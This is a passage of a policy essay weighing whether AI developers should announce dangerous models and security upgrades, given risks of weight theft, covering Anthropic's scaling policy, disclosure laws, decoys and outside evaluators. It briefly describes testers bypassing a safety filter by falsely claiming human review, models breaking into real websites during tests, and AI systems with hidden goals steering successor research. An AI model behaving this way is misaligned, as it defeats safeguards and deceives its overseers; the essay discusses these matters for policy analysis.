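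Karnofsky thinks the policy worked for Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests. Engineers had to build the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something very much like the policy.

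Writing the public report on ASL-3 also showed staff where the protections were weakest, because they had to gather information from across the company. When someone later proposed to relax a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This benefit comes from the announcement as well as the policy, since a company that doesn't report on its safeguards can weaken them without explaining why.

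Karnofsky is less sure about security, which matters more for theft. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and work harder on limiting outgoing data. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company also had to work out how data left its systems to install those limits, which made intrusions easier to detect. But Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. His doubts about this part of the policy are more credible because he has a stake in its success.

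Public thresholds can also distort a company's judgement of whether its models have crossed them. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or pause, because nobody knew how to provide the required security. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But if such pressure delays announcements, the public gets its warning late and thieves can infer less from a company's silence.

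A public promise doesn't guarantee visible results either. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed about keeping their promises. Security of model weights had the lowest average score, 22.9%. That could reflect poor security or companies' reluctance to describe it, and according to the study itself, full openness about such security could undermine it.

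### Whether rivals copy safeguards

Commercial competition can discourage safety work, because a company that spends months on safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic hopes competition can also encourage safety work, an effect it calls a "race to the top". Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

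OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have followed. Some also introduced filters like those in ASL-3. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause, since governments were also asking for such policies and many companies signed joint safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

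Most of this copying followed the 2023 policy, so it doesn't show that activation announcements were useful. An announcement can add evidence that a safeguard is effective and practical in a real product, and Anthropic said it hoped its ASL-3 report would help other companies build similar protections. Announcements are more likely to help in this way with filters than with security, because rivals and recruits can see for themselves whether a filter exists.

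Companies may also follow when another company weakens its commitments. GovAI worried that others would use Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as an excuse to weaken their own. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credited Anthropic for saying openly that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argued that breaking them had made future trust and coordination harder, including between companies and governments.

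### Warnings to defenders and lawmakers

OpenAI named the security community as one audience for its news about Astra. People who run banks, hospitals or power grids can respond to such news by installing updates faster, replacing old software and arranging extra staff before others get access to the model. These operators would have less time to prepare if someone stole the model, because the thief could use it before the release date.

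But OpenAI's first post gave them no specific flaw to fix, and 27 days is a short time for a large organisation. The warning was most useful to those who had already planned for such a model and needed to know when to act. Even that much notice isn't standard. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

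Lawmakers have used public disclosures to ask for more detail. After Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three real websites during tests, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information in August 2026. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the answers were incomplete and asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand, whether these three incidents were the only ones, and how close a model had come to obtaining funds. Members of Congress could hardly have asked these questions without the disclosure. Amodei has since proposed that the law require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and Lifland (2026) supported this on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

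Thresholds have been less persuasive. Anthropic had hoped that reaching one would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it acknowledged that its uncertainty about the results made a weak case. Lawmakers therefore find a precautionary activation of safeguards as hard to interpret as thieves do.

### The case against secret development

The strongest argument for publicity concerns models that companies keep to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made it in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He estimated that a new ability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer while using it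 to build stronger systems.

Under those conditions, Kokotajlo argued, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. An even smaller group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. They would be in a hurry and have reasons to believe that all was well. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a system with the wrong goals that its owners believed to be safe. If they got the goals right, the same small group would control a system powerful enough to let them take over a government.

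Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, raised similar concerns in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on what could go wrong when a company uses its most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them. A system with hidden goals might influence the research that produces its successors, and the company might gain great power without anyone noticing. The report found that there appeared to be no rules for such internal use.

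Kokotajlo had once opposed openness because he thought news of a breakthrough would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn of a breakthrough through spying. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders kept it secret from Congress but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

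If he is right about spying, China would learn little from an announcement, and the third premise of the argument that announcements help thieves fails. This is plausible given the current state of the companies' security. But one famous failure doesn't show how often secrecy fails, and a state with weaker spies than China's could still learn something. So could rival American companies, which presumably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos.

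Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish their best internal test scores and their reasons for thinking their systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He expected this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He accepted that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but wanted the weights to stay protected. The proposal does not require companies to reveal which of their security controls are unfinished.

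### Whether a few readers would be enough

Much of this checking doesn't obviously need a public audience. A few experts who can see confidential material may find more than thousands of people who can't. METR, which had such material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Habryka's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, stalled because he couldn't see the evidence. Apollo Research's report itself recommends "targeted transparency", meaning disclosure to selected people or bodies.

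One reply is that somebody has to choose those readers and ask them to look. Kokotajlo expected governments to bring in few outside experts, because each one might leak. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but, as Mowshowitz noted, had not done so. But the people who challenged the insider rule didn't need an invitation. A chosen reviewer might have spotted the footnote too, but a company that picks its reviewers can also decide what they examine.

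Readers given confidential access also can't embarrass a company unless they can publish what they find. METR could publish, so Anthropic faced a public verdict that its argument was inadequate. If METR had only been able to tell Anthropic privately, the company could have ignored the verdict with few consequences.

The objection is strongest for security, because a few skilled people with access can check whether a control works, and almost nobody else benefits from the details. The objection is weakest for warnings and for the race to the top, which depend on reaching many defenders, job candidates and customers. Even these groups mostly need to know what a model can do and whether its developer has kept its promises, and have little use for knowing how the weights are stored.

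### Weighing publicity against theft

Publicity could reduce theft even while attracting attackers, if it makes a company improve its security more than it otherwise would. The earlier example with three generations of model was about which model a thief would take, given a fixed number of attempts. In this one, also with invented numbers, an announcement can make an attack more likely.

| | Chance of an attack | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance of theft |
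|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Quiet upgrade | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Announced upgrade | 60% | 25% | 15% |

As in the earlier example, the chance of theft with the announced upgrade falls between those in the other two cases. The comparison changes if the company would have done less work without publicity. If it had still upgraded, but attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time, the chance of theft would be 40% × 37.5% = 15%, the same as with the announcement. Publicity therefore lowers the chance of theft only if the success rate would otherwise have stayed above 37.5%, meaning that the company would have made less than half of the improvement without publicity.

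Expressed as a probability, the break-even point is a 50% chance that a company would do the upgrade without publicity, assuming it would do either all of it or none. Publicity is a net benefit when the chance is lower than that.

The result depends heavily on how much the announcement raises the chance of an attack. If the chance rises only from 40% to 44%, the chance of theft is 11%, and publicity reduces theft if more than 27.5% of attacks would have succeeded without it. Publicity then needs to account for only a tenth of the improvement. This seems closer to Opus 4's case, since its label added little to what attackers could already learn from prices and benchmarks. An announcement that deterred attackers would reduce theft even if the company would have done all the same security work anyway.

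Karnofsky's account suggests that publicity strengthened Anthropic's security, but doesn't show by how much. He also credits the policy, which was public long before any model reached ASL-3. The activation announcement deserves credit only to the extent that staff worked harder because they expected to report the result.

The calculation leaves out the announcement's effect on other companies. Suppose a rival has an equally dangerous model and a 20% chance of losing it. If the announcement leads the rival to improve its security enough to bring that chance below 15%, the expected number of thefts across the two companies is lower than with a quiet upgrade. Nobody has shown that an activation announcement had this effect on a rival's security.

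It also leaves out every benefit unrelated to theft, including filters that stop ordinary misuse, time for defenders to prepare, better laws, and the chance that an outsider notices a dangerous mistake. Anyone deciding whether to disclose would have to weigh the five percentage points of added theft risk in the table against all of these. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's fears would readily accept that risk if a company were secretly using the model to build its successor. Disclosure prevents much less secrecy when a model is already on sale and outsiders can test it themselves, so more of its value has to come from the safeguards it brings about.

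## Announcing less, later or without naming the model

Besides announcing everything or keeping it secret, a developer can change which models get stronger security, when the public hears about it, and how much detail it publishes. Most of these changes make the company's claims harder for the public to check, because outsiders need some of the same facts to check them that a thief needs to choose a target.

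### Raising security early and for every model

If a company guards all its weights equally well, its security upgrades don't single out one model. Powell's defender uses this strategy, called pooling, to avoid revealing its weak site. An attacker can still learn that the company has become harder to steal from, but not which weights to take. The public loses little, since it can check progress towards a security goal without knowing which model prompted it.

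In 2025 Anthropic prepared its stronger protections early, but singled out Opus 4 by applying them to it alone. The ASL-3 label has since become less informative. By February 2026, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6, the less capable Sonnet 4.6 and some older models, though not for the small Haiku 4.5. A thief could learn little from the label except to ignore the weakest models. Anthropic presumably extended the protections because more of its models had become capable enough to need them, not to confuse anyone, but the effect resembles the earlier example in which a developer makes announcements for 80% of ordinary models.

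Security is easier to apply to every model than filters are. A filter adds cost and inconvenience to each model that has one, while a limit on data leaving a network protects all the weights stored there. A company could therefore apply the same security everywhere and use filters only on the models that need them. Customers would still notice which released products had filters, but they couldn't tell whether an unreleased model had them.

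Anthropic's published roadmap is the best public guide to what uniform security requires, although it gives no financial figures. Its list of security improvements due by July 2027 covers all the company's internal systems, and no particular model triggers it. Staff time seems to be the main constraint. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects, including work on isolated networks, from 15 May to 30 September so that the staff involved could concentrate on the broader list. By October, it was running work in its prototype isolated environments to measure how much productivity it would lose, but it hasn't published the result.

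Some controls disrupt work very little. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its stricter review of code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers. Others, such as making staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, are a constant nuisance. Isolation is probably the most disruptive, because researchers constantly move code and data in and out of the systems they use.

Suppose isolation slows research by 10%, and a fifth of a company's research involves its most valuable model. Isolating only that work would reduce the company's yearly progress by 2%, a delay of about one week. Isolating everything would delay it by about five weeks. That is a substantial delay to accept for hiding which model matters, compared with the lead of six to twelve months that Amodei estimated. It would be easier to justify if isolation also made theft much less likely to succeed.

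Uniform security also has to be in place in time, and Anthropic's target date is almost eight months after it reported meeting its threshold for automated research. Until then, it may have to either protect its most valuable models first, which could reveal them to an informant, or leave them with the same unfinished protection as the rest. Protecting them first is probably better, because an outsider can't see which weights are on an isolated network unless the company announces it, and an informant who can see that may well know which model is best anyway.

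### Reporting on a schedule

When a company reports regularly, an attacker can learn very little from the date of a report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a risk report every three to six months, describing the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The Next Web noted that the report published on 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, so it used all 30 days. Anthropic had to publish a report around then whatever it had built, so an attacker couldn't infer from the date that anything had changed.

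A report's contents can still reveal a model, because an honest report on a much more dangerous model has to describe it. The schedule mainly gives the developer time to finish its security work before the description appears. At the longest intervals the policy allows, Anthropic could have started using a model on 16 July 2026 and left it out of its risk reports until 14 February 2027, about seven months later. Kokotajlo worried about delays of this length.

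Anthropic's policy limits this delay. If the company determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, without waiting for the next scheduled report. The rule covers risks from automated research and from misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

The rule restores the signal that the schedule removed. Suppose Anthropic finds such a model in one reporting period out of four. A scheduled report appears whether or not Anthropic has found one, so an attacker who sees it still puts the chance at 25%. An unscheduled analysis of an internal model should appear only if Anthropic has found one, so its publication raises the attacker's estimate to nearly 100% before the attacker reads it. The attacker also learns that Anthropic made the finding within the past 30 days. If no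 such analysis appears, a patient attacker has some reason to keep waiting.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. That adds little to what a thief knows, because anyone can see the release. The 30-day rule matters for models that stay inside the company. Outsiders know least about these models, and Kokotajlo's case for disclosure is strongest for them, but the information the public wants about them is also what a thief wants.

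Anthropic has some discretion over when it delivers that news. The 30 days begin when it reaches its conclusion, not when staff start using the model, and it decides what counts as "significantly" riskier. It could put off the conclusion until a scheduled report was due, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary slowness. They could examine the delay later, because Anthropic has to explain in its next report how it decided to use such models between reports.

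A report published on the same day every month would inform the public almost as fast as the 30-day rule, and its timing would not alert an attacker. The attacker would have to rely on the contents, which the company can edit. The August report ran to 186 pages, so a monthly version would have to be far shorter to be practical. It might cover only changes in risk since the previous month and leave the full argument to the longer reports.

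### Leaving out what mainly helps thieves

Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with laws and contracts, protect trade secrets and privacy, and withhold information that someone could use to cause harm, among other reasons. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that many of them will be very general.

The 2025 report on ASL-3 shows that the public may lose little when a developer withholds details. Anthropic left out its weapons scenarios to avoid encouraging misuse, and wrote instead that making such weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently depends on a few difficult steps. It also disclosed that its filters initially covered only biological weapons, so readers could guess the type of weapon but not how it would be made. Outsiders could still test the filters through a bounty programme,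 which paid invited specialists for finding ways around them.

Anthropic now applies similar reasoning to theft. In its roadmap, it gives the risk of telling attackers too much about its current protections as one reason for redactions. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it withheld commercial secrets if the public benefit of publishing them didn't justify the exposure. The same test would help distinguish between some of the security details it published in 2025. Publishing the share of staff working on security let outsiders check the company against its own standard. Admitting that some controls still had exceptions and bypasses was honest, but it didn't show readers how serious these were, and it gave intruders a reason to look for them.

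A disclosed redaction can itself be a clue. Anthropic removed an entire appendix from its February 2026 risk report, including the title, for reasons of public safety. The appendix sat between an explanation of the ASL levels and an account of how the company protects its weights. Anthropic also removed a passage from a note on requiring a second employee to approve access to weights. An attacker can infer that this control has some sensitive feature, though not whether it is a weakness or an extra defence. A single statement that the company had left out some security details would reveal less, but it would be harder for outsiders to judge whether the company had cut too much.

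The duty to disclose redactions doesn't cover evidence that the company never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had requested comment, but that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Leaving out evidence in this way gives a thief no hint, but it also keeps ordinary readers from learning what is missing.

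Redactions also don't protect against a spy on the staff. Anthropic's policy requires it to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, so that people inside can object if the public version is misleading. If each of 200 readers has a 99.5% chance of keeping the contents secret, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. The company could leave the most dangerous security details out of the full report and have a smaller group review them, but then fewer people could object.

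### Neutral names

A neutral name makes an announcement harder to connect to a particular file. An intruder who has read about Model 2 still has to find out what Anthropic's engineers call it. That may take extra searches, each of which gives the company another chance to notice the intruder. But the intruder could probably identify the model by its size, its date or the number of machines running it.

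Withholding a model's name conceals little if the company compares the model with well-known products. The August report also covered a Model 1, which Mowshowitz describes as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. He concluded that Model 2, whose name Axios put in its headline, was probably the best model in the world, so a thief who had never heard of either model could now rank them.

Anthropic could have reported that at least one internal model was more capable than its products, and given its view of the risk without publishing any scores. Outsiders would then have had much less evidence for judging how dangerous the stronger model was. Scores allow independent checks. Mowshowitz, for example, used them to argue that Model 2 might be built for internal research rather than general use. As a compromise, Anthropic could give ranges of scores for its internal models as a group.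 Readers could then see how far the abilities of those models exceeded those of its public ones, but not whether one model accounted for the whole difference.

Neutral names can also make problems harder to trace later. If Anthropic sells a descendant of Model 2 under another name, customers may not be able to connect problems in the new product with what the company reported about Model 2. Anthropic could publish the connection once it has deleted Model 2's weights or a better model has made them less worth stealing.

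### Waiting until the upgrade is complete

If a company announces a security upgrade only after finishing it, attackers get no warning that better security is coming and no new reason to hurry. They may still learn from the announcement that the model is valuable, but by then they face the stronger defences. The public gets the same information later, and can ask about completed work rather than promises.

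Delaying an announcement is harmful when outsiders need a warning. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Astra until 28 August, when it restarted a large training run, hospitals and banks would have had six days' notice of the release instead of 27.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this conflict by publishing the news about Astra's abilities on 7 August and the account of its defences after completing them. Defenders elsewhere needed to know only about the abilities. Anyone who wanted to know whether it was safe for OpenAI to keep working on Astra would have had to wait, but a short statement that the company had paused work that didn't meet its new requirements would have partly answered that question without describing the gaps in its defences.

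If a company is allowed to delay an announcement until its security is ready, it could delay indefinitely, so it needs a deadline that it can't extend merely by being slow. Anthropic's 30-day rule sets one for internal models, but the policy doesn't allow extra time for unfinished security. The company might therefore have to publish its analysis while it was still upgrading its security, which would make it more important than usual to redact the state of the defences.

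### Decoys inside the network

Anthropic mentioned decoys in only one sentence of its 2025 report, where it listed "deception technology such as honeypots" among its tools for detecting threats. A honeypot is a system that looks valuable but exists only to attract intruders. Anthropic's earlier plans, from October 2024, also included fake weights.

Fake weights could work against a thief with few attempts. Suppose a network holds one real set of weights and three decoys of the same size, and the thief can't tell them apart. The first file it chooses has a 75% chance of being a decoy. Employees should have no reason to open a decoy, so even one attempt to read it is a strong sign of an intruder. If the thief keeps copying files until it has the real one, it will copy 2.5 on average, and the company may notice each transfer of terabytes.

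An old or deliberately weakened model would be a more convincing decoy than a file of random numbers. A thief could load part of the random file and find that it produced nonsense, whereas the model would run and give sensible answers. The thief might discover the difference only after testing it at length elsewhere. But the model would still be of some use to the thief, so the company would have to choose one whose loss it could accept. It would also need storage for the copies and a reliable way to stop its own engineers from using the wrong one. The list that identifies the real weights would become another target for spies.

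The company can do all this without lying to the public. It can disclose that it uses decoys, but not how many or where, and place the false files only in systems that no outsider has permission to enter. Decoys may even work better when attackers are told they exist, as happened in the Tularosa experiments. The company would have to tell anyone testing or auditing its models which ones were real.

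A company could instead falsely claim that an ordinary model had reached a dangerous threshold, hoping that thieves would waste an attempt on it. The claim would also mislead customers, hospitals preparing for attacks and lawmakers deciding whether to act. If anyone discovered the lie, people would have reason to doubt the company's next real warning. Activating safeguards as a precaution also leaves thieves less sure which models are dangerous, and it is honest if the company makes clear that the activation is precautionary.

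### When silence is a signal

Staying silent can fail, as a case from the Second World War shows, even though it seems to give an attacker the least information.

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything striking them. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov went to a library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the subject had become secret because someone was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

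Flyorov was right that fission research was being kept secret. American physicists had begun to withhold papers in 1940 so that Germany couldn't use them. His letter to Stalin was probably not decisive, since Soviet spies had been obtaining British documents about the bomb since 1941, but he had inferred that a bomb was being developed using only the journals in a library.

The missing papers were informative because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and many authors had stopped publishing on it at once. War work on other subjects could hardly explain why nearly all of them stopped. A gap in one company's announcements would usually be weaker evidence, because the company might just be late.

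How much an attacker can infer from a missing report depends on how regularly the company has reported. Suppose there is a 20% chance in any reporting period that the company has a model it wants to hide, and that it skips 80% of its reports when it does and 5% when it doesn't. In 100 periods, it will skip 20 reports on average, 16 of them while hiding a model. An attacker who notices a missing report should then be 80% sure that there is a secret model. If the company instead skips half its reports when it has nothing to hide, it will skip 56 reports in 100 periods, and the attacker should be only 29% sure.

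A developer that relies on a regular schedule to make publishing safe would therefore find it dangerous to stop. Anthropic's range of three to six months allows some slack, but readers would notice if no report had appeared after six months. They would also notice if a familiar sentence disappeared. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that none of its internal models had abilities beyond those of Claude Opus 4.6. If it had dropped the sentence in August without mentioning Model 2, careful readers would probably have guessed why.

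A company can avoid this problem by deciding what it won't discuss before it has anything to hide. If it never ranks its internal models, even when the ranking is harmless, its refusal reveals nothing. Anthropic can no longer easily adopt that practice. Stopping its reports altogether would also break its own policy and deprive the public of the checks those reports allow.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

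Anthropic and OpenAI recently tried to warn the public while withholding the most dangerous details. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They reported that the weaknesses didn't affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, and urged everyone to switch to those.

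By then, outsiders had spent three days working out what was wrong. On 2 December the NSA had told the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to speed up the move, and had mentioned discoveries by AI companies. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued the same day with OpenAI and six other large technology companies, supported the advice but didn't mention any discovery, so on its own it didn't indicate which companies had found something. This was a form of pooling, though the NSA had already narrowed the possibilities by mentioning AI companies.

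In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) inferred the likely target within hours. The NSA had asked organisations to look for several kinds of cryptography in their systems, including most elliptic curves, a family of methods that secures much of the web. It exempted two of the larger curves. It also left RSA, another common method, off the list and accepted it as a temporary substitute. Valsorda concluded that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

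He also learned from what the NSA left out. It hadn't mentioned any major progress in building quantum computers, so he reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary ones. Officials had written elsewhere that there was no "immediate and widespread" threat, which he thought might mean the attack was still too expensive for most organisations. Like Flyorov, he drew conclusions from what was missing, but he also had detailed instructions to work from.

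Other hints were less consistent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. A day later the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a version used in online finance. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed the report and added that the price of Bitcoin had fallen sharply, although there was no public evidence that the findings could expose the private keys of Bitcoin wallets. A vague warning can do harm because people also worry about things that may be safe.

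The algorithms were hard to hide because defenders have to know which ones to replace, and instructions detailed enough to help defenders also help an attacker guess which they are. The name of a dangerous AI model is easier to withhold. A bank preparing for AI-driven attacks needs to know what such a model can do and when others might get it, but it doesn't have to find and remove the model from its own systems.

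The two companies protected this information better by writing that they had tightened security around their "most capable models", without naming one or saying which had made the discovery. An intelligence service could learn that both companies had unreleased models able to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Because it would value that ability highly, it had a strong reason to try to steal from either company, but it would still need other sources to know which weights to take.

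## Telling governments and evaluators instead of the public

The NSA knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI told the public. A developer could likewise give a full account of a dangerous model to a few officials or outside experts and only an outline to everyone else. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice already divide information this way. The companies have also voluntarily given evaluators access to some of their records.

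### California's SB 53

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Its strictest rules cover developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally. They must also publish a report on each new model they deploy, summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

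Deploying a model means making it available to anyone outside the company other than testers, so selling it to a handful of partners counts. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

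The law lets developers redact published documents to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law therefore doesn't force a company to reveal which of its defences are unfinished. But it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have a dangerous model, as bait for thieves, would probably break it.

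The law does little to expose thefts of model weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would probably not have to report it.

### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

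A developer that follows the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers test results, every security measure, the attackers those measures are meant to stop, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. The developer can redact the report only on the basis of national security law. The office also receives the developer's complete safety framework, which estimates when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. These files would be more useful to a patient thief than any of the four announcements, because together they show how valuable a model is, how it is defended and when a more capable one is expected.

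The public receives much less. Developers publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their security. But the code is stricter than SB 53 about theft, requiring developers to tell the AI Office within five days of learning that someone has taken a model's weights.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, requiring public reports at deployment and confidential summaries about internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, rather than California's 15 days. New York's regulator can also share the confidential summaries with other government bodies, so more people could read them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

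The rules could still become stricter or looser. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's regulator may consider further publication requirements. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

### Whether the laws would have required the four announcements

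Claude Opus 4 came out before any of these rules applied. The table shows what the California and European rules would have required in each case if they had been in force. New York's rules would have required nearly the same things as California's.

| Announcement | California | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Public summary of the risk assessment by the day of release | Full report to the AI Office by release; public summary if necessary |
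| Astra, August and September 2026 | Public summary by 3 September, but nothing in August | Full report to the AI Office by release; public summary if necessary |
| Model 2, August 2026 | Confidential summary of any assessment of its internal use | No report of its own, because it was never on the market |
| Postponed training run, November 2026 | Nothing | Development plans, in confidence, whenever a report on another model was due |

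Anthropic would probably have had to disclose that Opus 4 might have reached the weapons threshold, because that was a result of its assessment. It could have left out the share of staff working on security and the admission that some controls had exceptions. OpenAI would have had to disclose Astra's cybersecurity rating by the day of release, but not 27 days earlier. No law required a public statement about Model 2 or the postponed run. Companies can therefore decide for themselves whether to make the most revealing announcements, which are those about unreleased models.

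California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so a company can make some of its promises binding. But Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with such legal requirements in separate documents. The policy's promise to publish analyses of risky internal models may therefore not be enforceable in California.

### Testing by government institutes

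The American and British governments knew a great deal about Opus 4 before the public did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute tested the company's filters on the model before release. Anthropic gave them versions with and without protection, details of how the filters worked, a record of known weaknesses, and the filters' scores as the tests ran.

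The testers found they could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the text. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. Anthropic published this account in September 2025, almost four months after the release. Private testing found problems that outsiders with less access might have missed, and attackers heard about the weaknesses only after they were patched.

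But this work concerned filters, and a thief who has the weights doesn't need to get past them. The work was also voluntary. Government testers can recommend better protection for the weights, but the company can ignore their advice or stop inviting them.

Testers also need good security. When OpenAI announced that outsiders would test Astra, it promised to recommend security controls to partners running the riskier tests. A state that couldn't break into OpenAI might have found it easier to break into one of those partners.

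### Reviewers who read the complete report

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive its risk reports with only legally necessary redactions. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess whether its reasoning is sound, whether they accept its reasons for redacting the public version, and whether the redacted passages matter to any disagreement they have with the company. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or architecture, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

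Anthropic must arrange a review, which may be private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Without such a request, it must arrange one only if a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out so much that outside researchers couldn't judge the overall risk. Highly capable models are those that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has met that threshold as a company, but its newest released model has not, so it is unclear whether this rule would apply to its next report.

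METR has already done several reviews of this kind. It received the complete text of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work (METR, 2026). For its review of the February risk report, METR saw five passages that the public version omitted, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on confidential evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take its word for.

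### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who reads a finished report depends on what the company chose to put in it. Testing a finished model can also miss problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

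In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because malicious actors could use some of it. The evaluators would study the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto these publications, though it can require some redactions.

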